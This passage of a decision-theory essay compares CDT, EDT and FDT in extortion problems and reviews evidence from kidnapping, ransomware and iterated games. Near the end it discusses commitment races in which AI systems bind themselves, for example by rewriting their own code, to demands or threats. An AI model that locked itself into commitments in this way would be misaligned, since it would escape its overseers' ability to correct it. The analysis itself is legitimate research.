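| Homeowner who would pay | gets the letter, loses $1,000 | gets no letter, loses $1,000,000 | $10,990 |
| Homeowner who would refuse | gets no letter, loses nothing | gets the letter, loses $1,000,000 | $10,000 |

As with the scandal letter, an EDT agent pays, because paying would be evidence that there are no termites, and a CDT agent refuses. Payers have termites just as often as refusers do, so the EDT agent spends money without lowering its risk of termites. An FDT agent also refuses, because its decision procedure affects whether the letter comes but not whether the house has termites.

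Some versions of EDT avoid the problem in the smoking lesion case because an agent that knows its own inclinations learns nothing more from its choice. Yudkowsky and Soares show that self-knowledge doesn't help in the extortion case. Even an EDT agent that is nearly sure it will pay still treats refusing as evidence of termites. It avoids this reasoning only if it is completely certain that it will refuse, because it then cannot work out what paying would indicate.

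XOR blackmail is not really extortion, because the predictor does no damage and never threatens to do any. Refusing is therefore better no matter how often refusers receive letters, and the threshold does not apply. The predictor exploits the EDT agent's willingness to pay for good news.

CDT agents avoid this trap but fall into another. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a seller who offers two closed boxes for $1 each. A buyer may take one or neither. The day before, the seller predicted what the buyer would do and put $3 into each box she expected him not to take. Both know that her predictions are right 75% of the time.

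Whichever box the buyer takes contains money only if the seller was wrong, which has a probability of 25%. Buying a box therefore has an expected value of 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25, so EDT and FDT agents don't buy.

A CDT agent values the boxes differently, because its choice cannot change what is already in them. Suppose it assigns probability a to the seller having predicted the first box, b to the second and c to neither, where a + b + c = 1. The first box then contains money with probability b + c and the second with probability a + c. These sum to 1 + c, so at least one box has a probability of 0.5 or more. The agent expects to gain at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 from that box, so it buys. After paying, it can infer from its choice that the box is probably empty, and it regrets the purchase.

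Oesterheld and Conitzer then turn this average loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. A CDT agent cannot bind itself on Monday to refuse the boxes. It expects to buy one on Tuesday and lose $0.25 on average, so it pays the $0.20. It could have kept its money by refusing on both days. The problem is what it would do on Tuesday, since an EDT agent that knew it would follow CDT on Tuesday would also pay on Monday.

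The seller needs to predict the buyer only slightly better than chance, though a defender of CDT might say that nobody could predict the buyer well enough. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. A CDT agent still expects to gain at least $0.05, and she makes $0.055 per sale on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention a program that had played about 2.2 million rounds of rock-paper-scissors against people by October 2020 and had won 61% more often than it lost. If the buyer is a deterministic program, a seller with its code can predict it perfectly.

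The buyer could toss a coin to choose a box, but a CDT agent never strictly prefers to do this, since at best it is indifferent between the boxes. The seller can also watch for coins and empty both boxes if she sees one. A CDT agent would then not toss a coin, because doing so would cause a loss, and the seller could go on selling boxes as before.

Here is how the theories do in the four situations, with a ransom of $10 and a harm of $50 in the last one.

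| Situation | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical blackmail, perfect prediction | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | $0 |
| XOR blackmail, 1% chance of termites | −$10,000 | −$10,990 | −$10,000 |
| Box sale, 75% accuracy | −$0.25 | $0 | $0 |
| Man who threatens only FDT agents, if they recognise him | $0 | $0 | −$10 |

Every theory loses in some cases, but some losses are stronger evidence against a theory than others. The buyer of a box and the homeowner with the letter could each have kept their money by doing nothing, while the victim of a threat loses something whatever they do. Oesterheld and Conitzer think that voluntary losses like the buyer's are more troubling than missing a prize in Newcomb's problem. Hardly anyone will offer a stranger a million dollars for being predictable, but anyone who can predict CDT agents has a reason to sell them boxes. An evaluator who finds no such sellers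 now should therefore be careful about assuming that there would be none if CDT agents with money were common.

### Telling threats from offers of trade

An agent that refuses threats has to recognise them. The driver in the desert and the extortionist both ask for 10, but if they aren't paid, the driver leaves the traveller to a bad fate, while the extortionist actively harms the victim. Agents benefit from being known to pay drivers and, if the threshold allows, to refuse extortionists.

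The obvious difference between extortion and trade is that an extortionist makes his victim worse off than before. The post *extortion and trade negotiations* makes this precise by comparing each outcome with a default, which is what happens if nobody makes a threat. In extortion, giving in leaves the victim worse off than the default, and carrying out the threat leaves both sides worse off than the default. A trader threatens only to walk away, which leaves the other side at the default. But people disagree about what the default is. In the Cuban missile crisis, the Americans thought it was a Cuba without nuclear missiles. The Soviet Union thought it was that countries could station missiles on their allies' territory, as the Americans were doing in Turkey. When a company wants to cut pay, the union may think the default is the usual wage, while the managers think it is a profitable company.

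The default could be what would have happened if the other agent had been absent, or what that agent would have done if it had expected no payment. Elhauge (2016), in *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings*, proposes a test of the second kind for courts. He calls a threat "contrived" if the threatened act would not have happened had threats been impossible. Otherwise it is a warning, and both sides benefit from the chance to agree on something better.

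Elhauge illustrates this with a 2010 US law that expanded Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Congress threatened to take existing Medicaid money away from any state that refused the expansion. He considers this threat contrived, because Congress preferred the existing programme to none and would have kept paying for it. Congress also said it would withhold the new money from those states, which was a warning, because it was offering that money only to get the expansion. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down the threat to the existing money but allowed Congress to withhold the new money.

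Someone who makes a contrived threat may still carry it out, from anger or to protect a reputation, so refusing can be unsafe even when the target knows the threat is contrived. But the threatener would have had no reason to make the threat if they had known the target would refuse. Refusing therefore deters threats if they are contrived and threateners can tell in advance who will refuse.

*extortion and trade negotiations* includes a hard case on which to compare these baselines. A photographer has a picture of an adulterous couple and offers to sell it to them. Suppose that he wants 10, that publication would cost the couple 50, and that a newspaper will give him 5 for the picture if they turn him down. He may have come by it in several ways:

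- By accident. He was working on a commission that covered his expenses, and the couple happened to be in the background.
- On purpose. He waits where such couples meet. A day there costs him 8, so he would not go for the newspaper's 5, but he will go for the couple's 10.
- By selection. He never planned to catch couples and just likes working in that spot. But photographers who like other spots earn 5 a day, spend 8 and go out of business, so only those like him are left.

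| How he got the picture | If he had not existed | Once he has the picture | If he had expected no payment | If couples never paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By accident | extortion | trade | trade | trade |
| On purpose | extortion | trade | extortion | extortion |
| By selection | extortion | trade | trade | extortion |

If the man who took the picture had not existed, there would have been no picture, so paying always leaves the couple worse off than that baseline. But if he took the picture by accident, they lose 50 by refusing, and refusing would not have stopped him from taking it. People who use this baseline will therefore refuse even when refusing is useless.

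The second baseline is the situation just before the threat, when the photographer already has the picture. Elhauge attributes a baseline of this sort to the economist Thomas Schelling. At that point the photographer will sell the picture to the newspaper if the couple refuse, so paying him always looks like a good trade. Couples who reason this way will keep paying him, so he will keep waiting for them. Elhauge avoids this by also counting as contrived any earlier step that would not have been worth taking without the prospect of a threat.

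Asking what this photographer would have done had he expected no payment gives sensible answers in the first two versions. It works less well in the third, where he would have been there anyway, even though he and others like him would go out of business if all couples stopped paying. A policy should be judged by how often people who follow it end up in such pictures, whatever anybody intended. The last column measures this frequency, which is the same quantity as e in the threshold, the chance that those who refuse suffer the harm.

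The photographer cannot know which couple will come along, so only couples as a group would gain by refusing, just as when threateners cannot tell individuals apart. Couples would have to agree on which demands to refuse, and a shared convention helps with this even if it is somewhat arbitrary. *extortion and trade negotiations* argues that settling on some default matters more than finding exactly the right one, because people can adjust to a default once they know it.

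Some people prefer to define threats in moral terms, which may help in assigning blame but is a poor guide to whom to pay. Berman (2010), in *Blackmail*, starts from the rule that one may ordinarily threaten to do whatever one may do, which he calls bargaining, and may not threaten what one may not do, which he calls extortion. A robber's threat to shoot is extortion under this rule, but refusing to pay achieves nothing if the robber would shoot refusers anyway. Conversely, *extortion and trade negotiations* notes that many boycotts during the American civil rights movement could count as extortion under some defaults, although they were meant to win fair treatment.

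Threats of prosecution are easier to deal with. Suppose a prosecutor will drop a case if a thief returns the money. The thief might call this extortion and adopt a policy of refusing. But prosecutors also want to deter other thieves, so they will charge him even if they know he will never give in. So e is close to 1 for a known refuser, and the thief should return the money.

Even in a trade, the traveller can be better off refusing some demands. Suppose the driver asks for 60 instead of 10. Paying would still leave the traveller 40 better off than being left in the desert, so by that comparison the offer is a trade. But many drivers who ask for 60 would have taken 10. If drivers know that a traveller never pays more than 10, those who can afford to will ask for 10, and the traveller gains 90. Those who need 60 will drive on. Refusing high fares is better if fewer than five drivers in nine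 need 60, and paying is better if more do. A rule of accepting trades and refusing threats can therefore leave the traveller worse off, because it accepts some high fares that are worth refusing.

An agent that confuses trades with threats can easily lose more than it saves by refusing threats. Suppose it meets equal numbers of drivers and responsive threateners, all of whom predict it perfectly. Refusing threats saves it 10 per threatener, but it loses a rescue worth 90 for each driver it mistakes for an extortionist. If it misjudges more than one driver in nine, it would do better to pay everyone who asks.

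## Evidence on whether extortionists adapt to their targets

A lone refuser benefits if extortionists choose targets by checking whether each person is likely to pay, but gains almost nothing if they know only how often similar people pay. Most of the evidence concerns groups.

### Kidnapping

The United States and Britain refuse to make concessions to terrorists who kidnap their citizens, while other governments often give in. In *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, Brandt, George and Sandler (2016) sorted countries into three groups by how often they granted concessions, then modelled kidnappings over time as random events whose average rate can jump at dates estimated from the data. Depending on the group of countries, terrorists' successes in negotiations led to 64% to 87% more kidnappings in 2001–2013 and 26% to 57% more in 1978–2013.

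Even at face value, these effects are small compared with what would justify refusing. If concessions raise kidnappings by 87%, a government that would face 100 kidnappings by refusing would face 187 by conceding. Refusing is then better only if a refused demand does less than 1.87 times as much harm as a concession. With the smallest estimate, 26%, the limit is 1.26 times. In the running example, a refused demand does five times as much harm, so paying would still be better. A government can reasonably reply that ransoms also fund later attacks, so each concession does more harm than the loss of the money alone.

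The increase in kidnappings may not come from terrorists choosing targets who pay. A group that is gaining ground will probably take more hostages and also win more concessions. Ransoms can also fund more kidnappers, who then seize whoever they can find. In either case, kidnappings would rise after concessions even if the kidnappers ignored nationality.

*Four Myths About Ransoms*, which argues that governments should pay, questions whether money is the kidnappers' motive. It says that most terrorist kidnappers begin with political demands and ask for a ransom later as a "Plan B". ISIS made no ransom demands for 17 hostages in Syria until many months after their capture, and it reportedly asked for 100 million euros for the American journalist James Foley, which suggests that it did not much expect to be paid. A kidnapper who wants publicity is an unresponsive threatener, at least when it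 comes to ransoms.

Christopher Mellon, Peter Bergen and David Sterman compared Western hostages by nationality in *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?*, a 2017 report from the think tank New America. They found that kidnappers did not disproportionately take citizens of countries that pay ransoms. Jihadist groups freed 81% of their European hostages but only 25% of their American ones. However, a comparison between countries can miss the deterrent effect of refusing to pay if Americans are attractive targets for other reasons. Terrorists kidnapped more Americans than citizens of any other country after 2001, and Sandler believes that they would have kidnapped even more if Washington had paid.

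Brandt and colleagues' comparison over time is better suited to this question, because the appeal of American hostages as such changes slowly. But it may mistake the growth of terrorist groups for a response to concessions. It is therefore plausible that kidnappers respond modestly to a country's policy, but nobody has shown a response large enough to make refusing concessions safe for the hostages.

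### Falling payments and rising attacks

Ransomware gangs attack far more often than kidnappers do, and many of their victims now refuse to pay. Among clients of Coveware, which helps victims respond to extortion, the share who paid fell from 36% in the second quarter of 2024 to 19% in the second quarter of 2026. That was the lowest on record, according to *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026), a report from Coveware's owner, Veeam. The rate rose slightly in the third quarter, which Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) attributes to ordinary variation.

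Other counts give very different payment rates. Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments, found a drop in the share of victims who paid from 63.8% in 2024 to 28.8% in 2025, according to Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*. But Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a survey of 2,158 people in 17 countries, reports that 48% of victims whose data had been encrypted paid, about the same as in the previous four years. Coveware's clients, who Veeam warns are not a representative sample, include many victims whose data attackers copied but did not encrypt. The fall in payment rates may therefore be mostly among victims who can carry on working without the attacker's help.

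If gangs responded strongly to refusals, attacks should have fallen too. Instead, the claimed attacks in Chainalysis's data rose by 50% in 2025. *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Check Point counted a record 2,830 victims in the third quarter of 2026. Such counts usually come from websites where gangs name victims who have not paid, so more refusals can raise the count even if the number of attacks stays the same, which may explain some of the rise.

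A simpler explanation is that attacks are still profitable. Hinton (2026), in *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds*, gives figures from the security firm GuidePoint for the third quarters of 2025 and 2026. The share of its clients who paid fell from 50% to just under 21%, while the average payment rose from $240,000 to $321,000. The attackers' average revenue per case therefore fell from $120,000 to about $66,000. The 2026 figures come from only 29 cases, about six of which ended in payment, and GuidePoint's cases tend to be severe. But a gang averaging that much per case has no reason to stop unless each attack costs tens of thousands of dollars.

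The gang Cl0p tested how low the payment rate can go. It buys a previously unknown flaw in widely used software, steals data from as many of the software's users as it can, and then demands money from each. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) estimates how its first four campaigns went:

| Software attacked | Organisations affected | Share that paid | Implied number of payers |
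|---|---|---|---|
| Accellion, 2021 | over 100 | about 25% | 25 or more |
| GoAnywhere, 2023 | 100–150 | about 20% | 20–30 |
| MOVEit, 2023 | 2,000–3,000 | about 2.5% | 50–75 |
| Cleo, 2024 | several hundred | none among Coveware's cases | perhaps none |

More victims may have paid in the third campaign than in either of the first two, even though 97% refused. Cl0p can use one exploit against many organizations, so each extra victim costs it very little. After the fourth campaign apparently earned nothing, Cl0p launched a fifth in 2025, against Oracle's business software. That campaign also did badly, even though the stolen data were sensitive and victims generally could not work out what Cl0p had taken.

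Coveware expects gangs to respond to mass refusal by returning to encryption, because victims who cannot work are more likely to pay. If they do, refusal will have led them to switch to a kind of threat that is worse for the refusers.

Most victims who refuse to pay do so because paying would gain them little, not because they want to deter future attacks. Victims who pay to have stolen data deleted can't verify that it was, and the police found that the gang LockBit had kept data it had promised to delete. Victims who pay usually still have to notify regulators and may still face lawsuits. Since a company that pays loses the ransom and still suffers much of the harm, a CDT agent would often refuse. Falling payment rates are therefore poor evidence that companies have adopted the kind of policy that FDT recommends.

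### What attackers look for

Attackers choose targets more by what a victim stands to lose than by whether it has a policy of refusing to pay. Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) distinguishes cheap, high-volume campaigns against mid-sized firms from costly intrusions aimed at large ones. In 2026 the Silent Ransom Group targeted law firms, whose clients' secrets give it leverage. It studied partners' web pages, phoned the partners while posing as technical support, and sometimes walked into their offices. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) found that the number of employees is a poor predictor of the risk of extortion, and that opportunists use any way in they can find.

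An attacker who has broken into a network can learn more about the victim. University of Twente researchers studied 481 ransomware attacks reported by the Dutch police and an incident response company. Insured victims paid up to 2.8 times as much as others but did not pay more often. Attackers may be finding the insurance policy and raising the price, as the headline of TechRadar's *Ransomware operators are demanding more if they detect cyber-insurance* suggests. Insured victims might also bargain less hard because someone else is paying. The same article reports that victims with backups were 27 times less likely to pay. Knowing who has backups would help an attacker a lot, but he often finds out only after breaking in.

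A past payment is better evidence that a company will pay than anything on its website. In a Proofpoint survey of almost 1,000 security professionals, 37% of those who paid faced another demand, according to TechRadar's *Bad news — paying a ransomware demand might cause hackers to come back*. We can't attribute this to the payment without knowing how often attackers return to those who refuse. Still, it suggests that paying costs more than the initial ransom. If 37% of payers in the running example have to pay a second 10, payers lose 13.7 on average, and the refusal threshold rises from 20% to 27.4%.

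Others can learn that a victim paid an extortionist even if the victim wanted to keep it secret. In 2026 someone leaked the Silent Ransom Group's internal chats, which identified several victims who had paid to keep their cases quiet.

### Where governments forbid payment

A ban comes closer to a test of refusal, because it changes what a whole group will do at a known date. North Carolina banned state and local government bodies from paying ransoms in November 2021. Florida followed on 1 July 2022, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *Ransomware*. Comparitech's *Ransomware attacks on US government organizations have cost over $1.09 billion* counts the attacks on government bodies that became public:

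| Year | North Carolina | Florida | Whole country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 6 | 8 | 118 |
| 2020 | 3 | 7 | 93 |
| 2021 | 1 | 2 | 59 |
| 2022 | 1 | 1 | 41 |
| 2023 | 2 | 5 | 83 |
| 2024 | 2 | 8 | 88 |

Both states' figures fell around the time of the bans, but so did the national figure. In 2019–2021 the two states had 27 of the country's 270 attacks, or 10.0%. In 2023–2024 they had 17 of 171, or 9.9%. (This leaves out 2022, when Florida's ban began halfway through the year.) With so few attacks, chance could easily hide a fall of a quarter, but a fall of half would probably have shown up.

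The counts also omit many attacks. Comparitech found one attack on a North Carolina government body in 2022, but Government Technology's *Experts Remain Divided on N.C. Ransomware Payment Ban* (2022) lists ten on the state's public bodies in the first half of that year, five of them on schools and colleges. The state itself recorded more attacks in 2022 than in 2021, but fewer than the 17 in 2020.

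Attackers may not have known about the bans. Brett Callow, a threat analyst at the security company Emsisoft, told Cybersecurity Dive that criminals in Russia may not realise that a state has a ban, or even that a victim is in that state. He thinks they would certainly notice a national ban. Attackers may also doubt that a state would keep to its ban. One consultant in North Carolina predicted that officials would quickly break the ban if an attack disabled an emergency call centre. A gang that can sell stolen data may also attack an organisation that it knows will not pay.

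Daniel, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Roadmap to Potential Prohibition of Ransomware Payments*, also saw no clear decrease in attacks where governments had imposed limited bans on ransom payments. They lead the Ransomware Task Force, a group of security specialists from government and industry, and oppose a general ban until organisations are better prepared. They expect attackers to prefer targets with a publicly known exemption, and to test a government's resolve by attacking essential services. If they are right, attackers respond to who will pay, but a ban could do great damage before it deterred them.

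A planned ban in Britain would provide a larger test. On 3 December 2026 the government confirmed that it will ban ransomware payments by public bodies, including hospitals, schools and councils, and by operators of critical infrastructure such as power stations. The ban is not yet law, but the government plans to include it in the National Security Bill (Cabinet Office, *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware*, 2026). Medium and large businesses will have to report attacks but may still pay. The government had also planned to make other victims announce their intention to pay, so that officials could block some payments, but Martin (2026), in *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements*, found no mention of this in the new plan.

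The government will tell infrastructure operators privately that the ban covers them, and for security reasons will not publish a full list. Martin asked how the ban would deter attackers who cannot tell whether a victim is allowed to pay, and got no answer. The secrecy matters mainly for infrastructure companies, because anyone can recognise a hospital or a school. It removes some of the deterrence that makes refusing to pay worthwhile. If attacks on hospitals fall relative to attacks on private firms of similar size and security, that will be much better evidence that extortionists adapt to their targets than anything from North Carolina or Florida.

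### Extortion in repeated games

In 2012, the computational scientist William Press and the physicist Freeman Dyson described a subtler form of extortion, in which one player never states a threat but makes the other's best results depend on giving in. Their paper, *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, used the repeated prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs from the earlier tit-for-tat example (3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and, when only one player defects, 5 for the defector and 0 for the other).

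In one of their strategies, the extortioner chooses its next move at random, with chances that depend only on the last round:

| Last round | Chance that the extortioner cooperates next | Change from what it just did | Extortioner's payoff above 1, minus three times the opponent's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 | −2/13 | 2 − 3 × 2 = −4 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 1/2 | −1/2 | −1 − 3 × 4 = −13 |
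| Only the opponent cooperated | 7/26 | +7/26 | 4 − 3 × (−1) = 7 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each number in the third column is the number in the fourth divided by 26. Over a long game, the changes in the third column must average zero, because the extortioner's rate of cooperation cannot rise or fall forever. The fourth column must then average zero too, which means the extortioner's average payoff will exceed 1 by three times as much as the opponent's does, whatever the opponent does.

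If the opponent always defects, both players average 1 point per round. If it cooperates at random half the time, it averages 1.52 and the extortioner 2.56. If it always cooperates, the extortioner cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11, and the opponent averages 1.91 and the extortioner 3.73. An opponent that gradually adjusts its play towards whatever earns more will therefore end up always cooperating. It does better than when it started, but the extortioner gets most of the gain.

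The extortioner succeeds because it does not adapt. Suppose it switched to tit-for-tat when an opponent held out. Compared with giving in, the opponent would score 0.91 less per round while holding out and 1.09 more per round during the fair play that followed. The opponent would score more overall if the fair play lasted more than five sixths as long as the holding out. Press and Dyson likewise note that the game resembles an ultimatum game once the opponent understands what the extortioner is doing.

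In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (2014), Christian Hilbe, Torsten Röhl and Manfred Milinski had each participant play 60 rounds against a computer program that was either extortionate or generous. A generous program aims at mutual cooperation and bears more of the loss than its opponent when cooperation fails. The extortionate programs earned more than the people they played against, but they earned less than the generous programs because people refused to cooperate fully with extortioners. This refusal cost the extortionate programs more money than it cost the people.

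Zhijian Wang and colleagues reported a different result in *Extortion can outperform generosity in iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2016). Their participants knew that they were playing against a computer, and they played for much longer. Once they had learned the game, they cooperated about as much with extortionate programs as with generous ones, and the extortionate programs earned more. People may hold out only when they think the other side could give way, although the longer game could also explain the difference. Every extortioner in these experiments was a fixed program, so the experiments tested only how targets adapt.

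### Exploiting a learning program

A program that learns by trial and error is an even easier target, especially for someone who knows how it learns. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Yuan Deng, Jon Schneider and Balasubramanian Sivan, 2019) considers the opponent of a no-regret learner, meaning a learner whose external regret per round shrinks towards zero. Under mild assumptions, the opponent can get at least its Stackelberg value, which is what it would get by publicly committing to the best fixed mix of moves and letting the learner make its best reply.

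For extortion this is bad enough, since a learner comes to pay an extortionist who always carries out his threats.

Sometimes an informed opponent can get much more. In an example based on a game from the paper, the opponent chooses Up or Down and the learner chooses Left, Middle or Right. Each cell gives the opponent's payoff and then the learner's:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
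| Up | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Down | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The opponent wants to play Down while the learner plays Right. But if the opponent commits to Down, the learner will choose Middle. To make Right a best reply, the opponent has to play Up at least half the time, and its average payoff is then at most 0. Its Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

Now suppose the learner always picks the move with the best total so far, and the opponent plays Up for 50 rounds and Down for the next 50. At the halfway point, Left has a total of 5, Middle −50 and Right 0. After the switch, Left loses its lead in about five rounds. Middle is now the best reply, but it needs all 50 rounds to make up for its bad start, so the learner plays Right until the end. The opponent collects about 90 over the 100 rounds.

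The learner earns about 0 in total. Playing any single move in every round would not have earned it more, so it has no regret by the usual measure. But it would have earned about 45 more by replacing every Right with Middle. Researchers call this shortfall swap regret. Deng and colleagues proved that an opponent facing a learner with low swap regret cannot get more than its own Stackelberg value, apart from an amount per round that shrinks to zero.

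Many standard algorithms lack this protection because they favour moves with good past averages. *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games*, by Eshwar Ram Arunachaleswaran, Natalie Collina and Schneider (2024), shows that for some of the best-known ones, another algorithm does at least as well in the long run against every informed opponent and much better against some. Learners with low swap regret do not have this defect, but low swap regret does not stop them from paying the committed extortionist, because paying is the best reply to him.

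### Response rules that fit the evidence

For ransomware, an evaluator should start by assuming that gangs attack anyone within reach as long as the average victim brings in more than an attack costs, and that they set the demand by what the victim seems able to pay. Gangs that pursue law firms are more selective, but they still select by sector. The evidence is consistent with terrorist kidnappers responding moderately to a country's record. Brandt and colleagues' estimates imply that a government that refuses suffers 21% to 47% fewer kidnappings than it would if it conceded.

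Under the ransomware rule, a lone refuser receives about as many threats as a payer. An FDT agent that knows this will pay whenever a CDT agent would, so human extortionists of this kind make almost no difference to how the two theories compare. If a tenth of extortionists checked individuals, and the agent could recognise them, FDT would gain only 1 per extortionist in the running example. A rule that everybody must refuse could still do much better if attackers knew of it and believed it.

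These findings come from criminals who can rarely tell in advance whether a victim will pay, so they don't directly show how a near-perfect predictor would behave. Better foresight protects refusers only if the extortionist loses something by threatening them. With the costs used earlier, he loses 3 on each refuser. If half of his targets refuse, knowing which ones saves him an average of 1.5 per target, so he will find out if doing so costs less than that. A kidnapper who must guard a hostage for months has a strong reason to find out. A gang that has already copied a company's files, and can sell them if the company refuses, has hardly any reason to spare a company it predicts will refuse, and may use its predictions only to set a higher price.

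## Comparing theories when both sides can commit

An extortionist who can foresee refusals may spare the people who would refuse. He can also bind himself to punish every refusal, leaving anyone who hears of this to choose between paying and suffering the harm. Before he does, his target can make itself unable to pay. Once both sides can make commitments, meaning binding decisions on future conduct that others can learn of, an agent's results depend on which side commits before learning what the other has done, and the definitions of CDT, EDT and FDT don't specify this.

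### Carrying out a threat that has failed

The earlier examples assumed that an extortionist carries out his threat when the target refuses. But doing so leaves him 2 worse off, so a target that knows he can back down has little reason to pay. Schelling explained in the 1950s how people can profit by giving up the freedom to back down. In his example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, who wants the seller to believe he won't pay more than $16,000. The buyer can make this true by betting someone $5,000 that he won't. Any higher price would then cost him more than $21,000 in all, so a seller who learns of the bet has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale. If the seller has made a similar bet about a higher price, there is no sale.

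Philosophers have asked whether someone without such a bet should still carry out a threat that has failed. Gauthier argued in 1984 that they should, provided it was rational to form the intention because of its power to deter. Ten years later he had changed his mind and used a new test, which compares carrying out a plan with never having adopted it. The traveller who pays the driver passes, because he ends up with 90 and would have had nothing if he had been unwilling to pay. An extortionist who carries out a failed threat loses 3 and would have lost nothing if he had never made it, so he should back down. A target that refuses and suffers the harm also fails, because it loses 50 and would have lost only 10 if its policy had been to pay.

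Parfit gave the same answer about threats as about the hitchhiker's promise. He held that it may be rational to become someone who carries out threats, but not to carry out a threat once it has failed. He remarks that the victim in his island story escapes only because the threatener foolishly never threatened to disregard a change of disposition. A more careful threatener would have bound himself to set off the bomb however the victim's disposition changed, so to escape, the victim would have had to change before the threatener did this.

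In the running example, the extortionist has much less to fear from a clash than the target does. Suppose each side must decide whether to bind itself without knowing whether the other has. By the earlier thresholds, an extortionist who binds himself profits if fewer than three in four targets have bound themselves, while a target that binds itself never to pay comes out ahead only if fewer than one in five extortionists have bound themselves. Committing blindly therefore benefits extortionists in many conditions where it would harm targets.

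### The race to commit

In *The Commitment Races problem*, Daniel Kokotajlo describes the general difficulty using agents that choose actions only by their expected consequences and don't care how a situation came about. CDT agents fit this description, and EDT agents usually act the same way once they know what the other side has committed to.

Such agents threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate. They also give in to credible threats when resisting would leave them worse off, even if the threatener set up the choice on purpose. Concern for reputation often restrains them, as when a child refuses to give a bully his lunch money because giving in would invite more bullying. But when the stakes are high enough, or few others will hear about it, the agent that commits first can largely control what the other does. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards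 each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, because the other can then only swerve or crash. If both throw out their wheels at the same moment, they crash.

For Kokotajlo, an agent commits "first" if it commits before it learns of the other's commitment, regardless of which came earlier in time. Two companies that write their policies ten years apart can both be first if the younger company has never heard of the older one's policy. An agent can also learn of a commitment by predicting it, so it may lose the first move just by thinking hard about the other side. All the agents would benefit from learning more before they commit, but each has a reason to commit while it still knows little.

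Becoming updateless is an extreme case. The agent uses its current beliefs to settle, in one step, how it will respond to every demand and threat it might ever hear of. Kokotajlo compares this to making many commitments at once. An agent that does this sooner can influence more of other agents' behaviour, but it knows less when it commits. Kokotajlo resolved to be updateless when he first learned of the idea, and he is now glad that he had no way to bind himself.

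Commitments can clash even when both sides only want to protect themselves. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two AI systems each resolve to punish bullies, then meet years later and find that they disagree about what bullying is. Suppose the two systems, A and B, have 100 to divide, and B has no use for more than 50. A thinks each side should get the same fraction of the most it could hope for, which economists call the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. That gives A two thirds of 100, about 67, and B two thirds of 50, about 33. B prefers the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two gains and gives each side 50. Each side sees the other's demand as bullying and has bound itself to punish it.

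Even if ruinous fights of this kind are fairly rare among people, Kokotajlo argues that AI systems may be more prone to them. An AI system could bind itself by rewriting its own code, which people can't do, and others might find its commitments easier to believe. Some AI systems may also be harder to retaliate against. He isn't certain that the problem is big, but he thinks the stakes are high enough to justify much more work on it.

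### Dividing 100

Two agents have 100 to divide. If neither commits in advance, they split it evenly. Each can instead race, which means trying to commit to a demand for 60 before hearing from the other. If only one races, the other accepts 40, because refusing would leave it with nothing. If both race, then with probability d each commits without having seen the other's commitment, and both get nothing. Otherwise, one commits first and gets 60, and the other gets 40. Each agent is equally likely to be first. The table gives one agent's average payoff.

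| | The other races | The other waits |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 50(1 − d) | 60 |
| Wait | 40 | 50 |

Racing is better against an agent that waits. It is also better against an agent that races if 50(1 − d) is more than 40, that is, if d is below 0.2. Each agent then does better by racing whatever the other does, but both would do better if neither raced. With d at 0.1, for example, two racers average 45 each instead of 50. If d is above 0.2, the game resembles Chicken, and each agent wants to race only if the other won't.

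DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes how such a clash could happen between AI systems. Each system can lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource, but the other needs time to verify the commitment. If both lock in their demands during that delay, they discover the conflict too late. An agent might try to avoid this by committing to demand 60% unless it finds that the other has made an incompatible commitment. DiGiovanni points out that the other agent could exploit this exception by making a high demand and waiting for the first to withdraw, so each may prefer to commit without it.

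CDT agents that can bind themselves will race when d is below 0.2, because committing causes the other side to give way. FDT agents may wait if they think the other agent reasons as they do. Suppose d is 0.1 and an FDT agent thinks there is a probability k that the other's choice will match its own because both follow the same procedure, and that the other will race otherwise. Racing is then worth 45. Waiting is worth 50 with probability k and 40 otherwise, an average of 40 + 10k, so the agent should wait if k is above one half. An EDT agent reaches the same answer if it treats its own choice as equally strong evidence about the other's. FDT agents that recognise each other therefore get 50 each, compared with 45 for CDT agents. Among strangers who race, FDT agents also race and get 45.

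### Accepting unfair demands at random

Yudkowsky thinks sensible agents wouldn't get into such races, because committing to an unfair demand would gain them nothing. Suppose an agent considers 50 each fair and hears a demand for 60. It accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. The demander then expects slightly less than 5/6 × 60 = 50, so he would have done at least as well by asking for half. The agent responds this way whether the demand came early or late, and whether or not the demander can still withdraw it, so nobody gains by committing sooner.

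For any demand x above 50, the acceptance probability has to be just below 50/x:

| Demand | Chance of acceptance, just under | Demander's average, just under | Responder's average, about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 83% | 50 | 33 |
| 70 | 71% | 50 | 21 |
| 80 | 63% | 50 | 13 |
| 90 | 56% | 50 | 6 |

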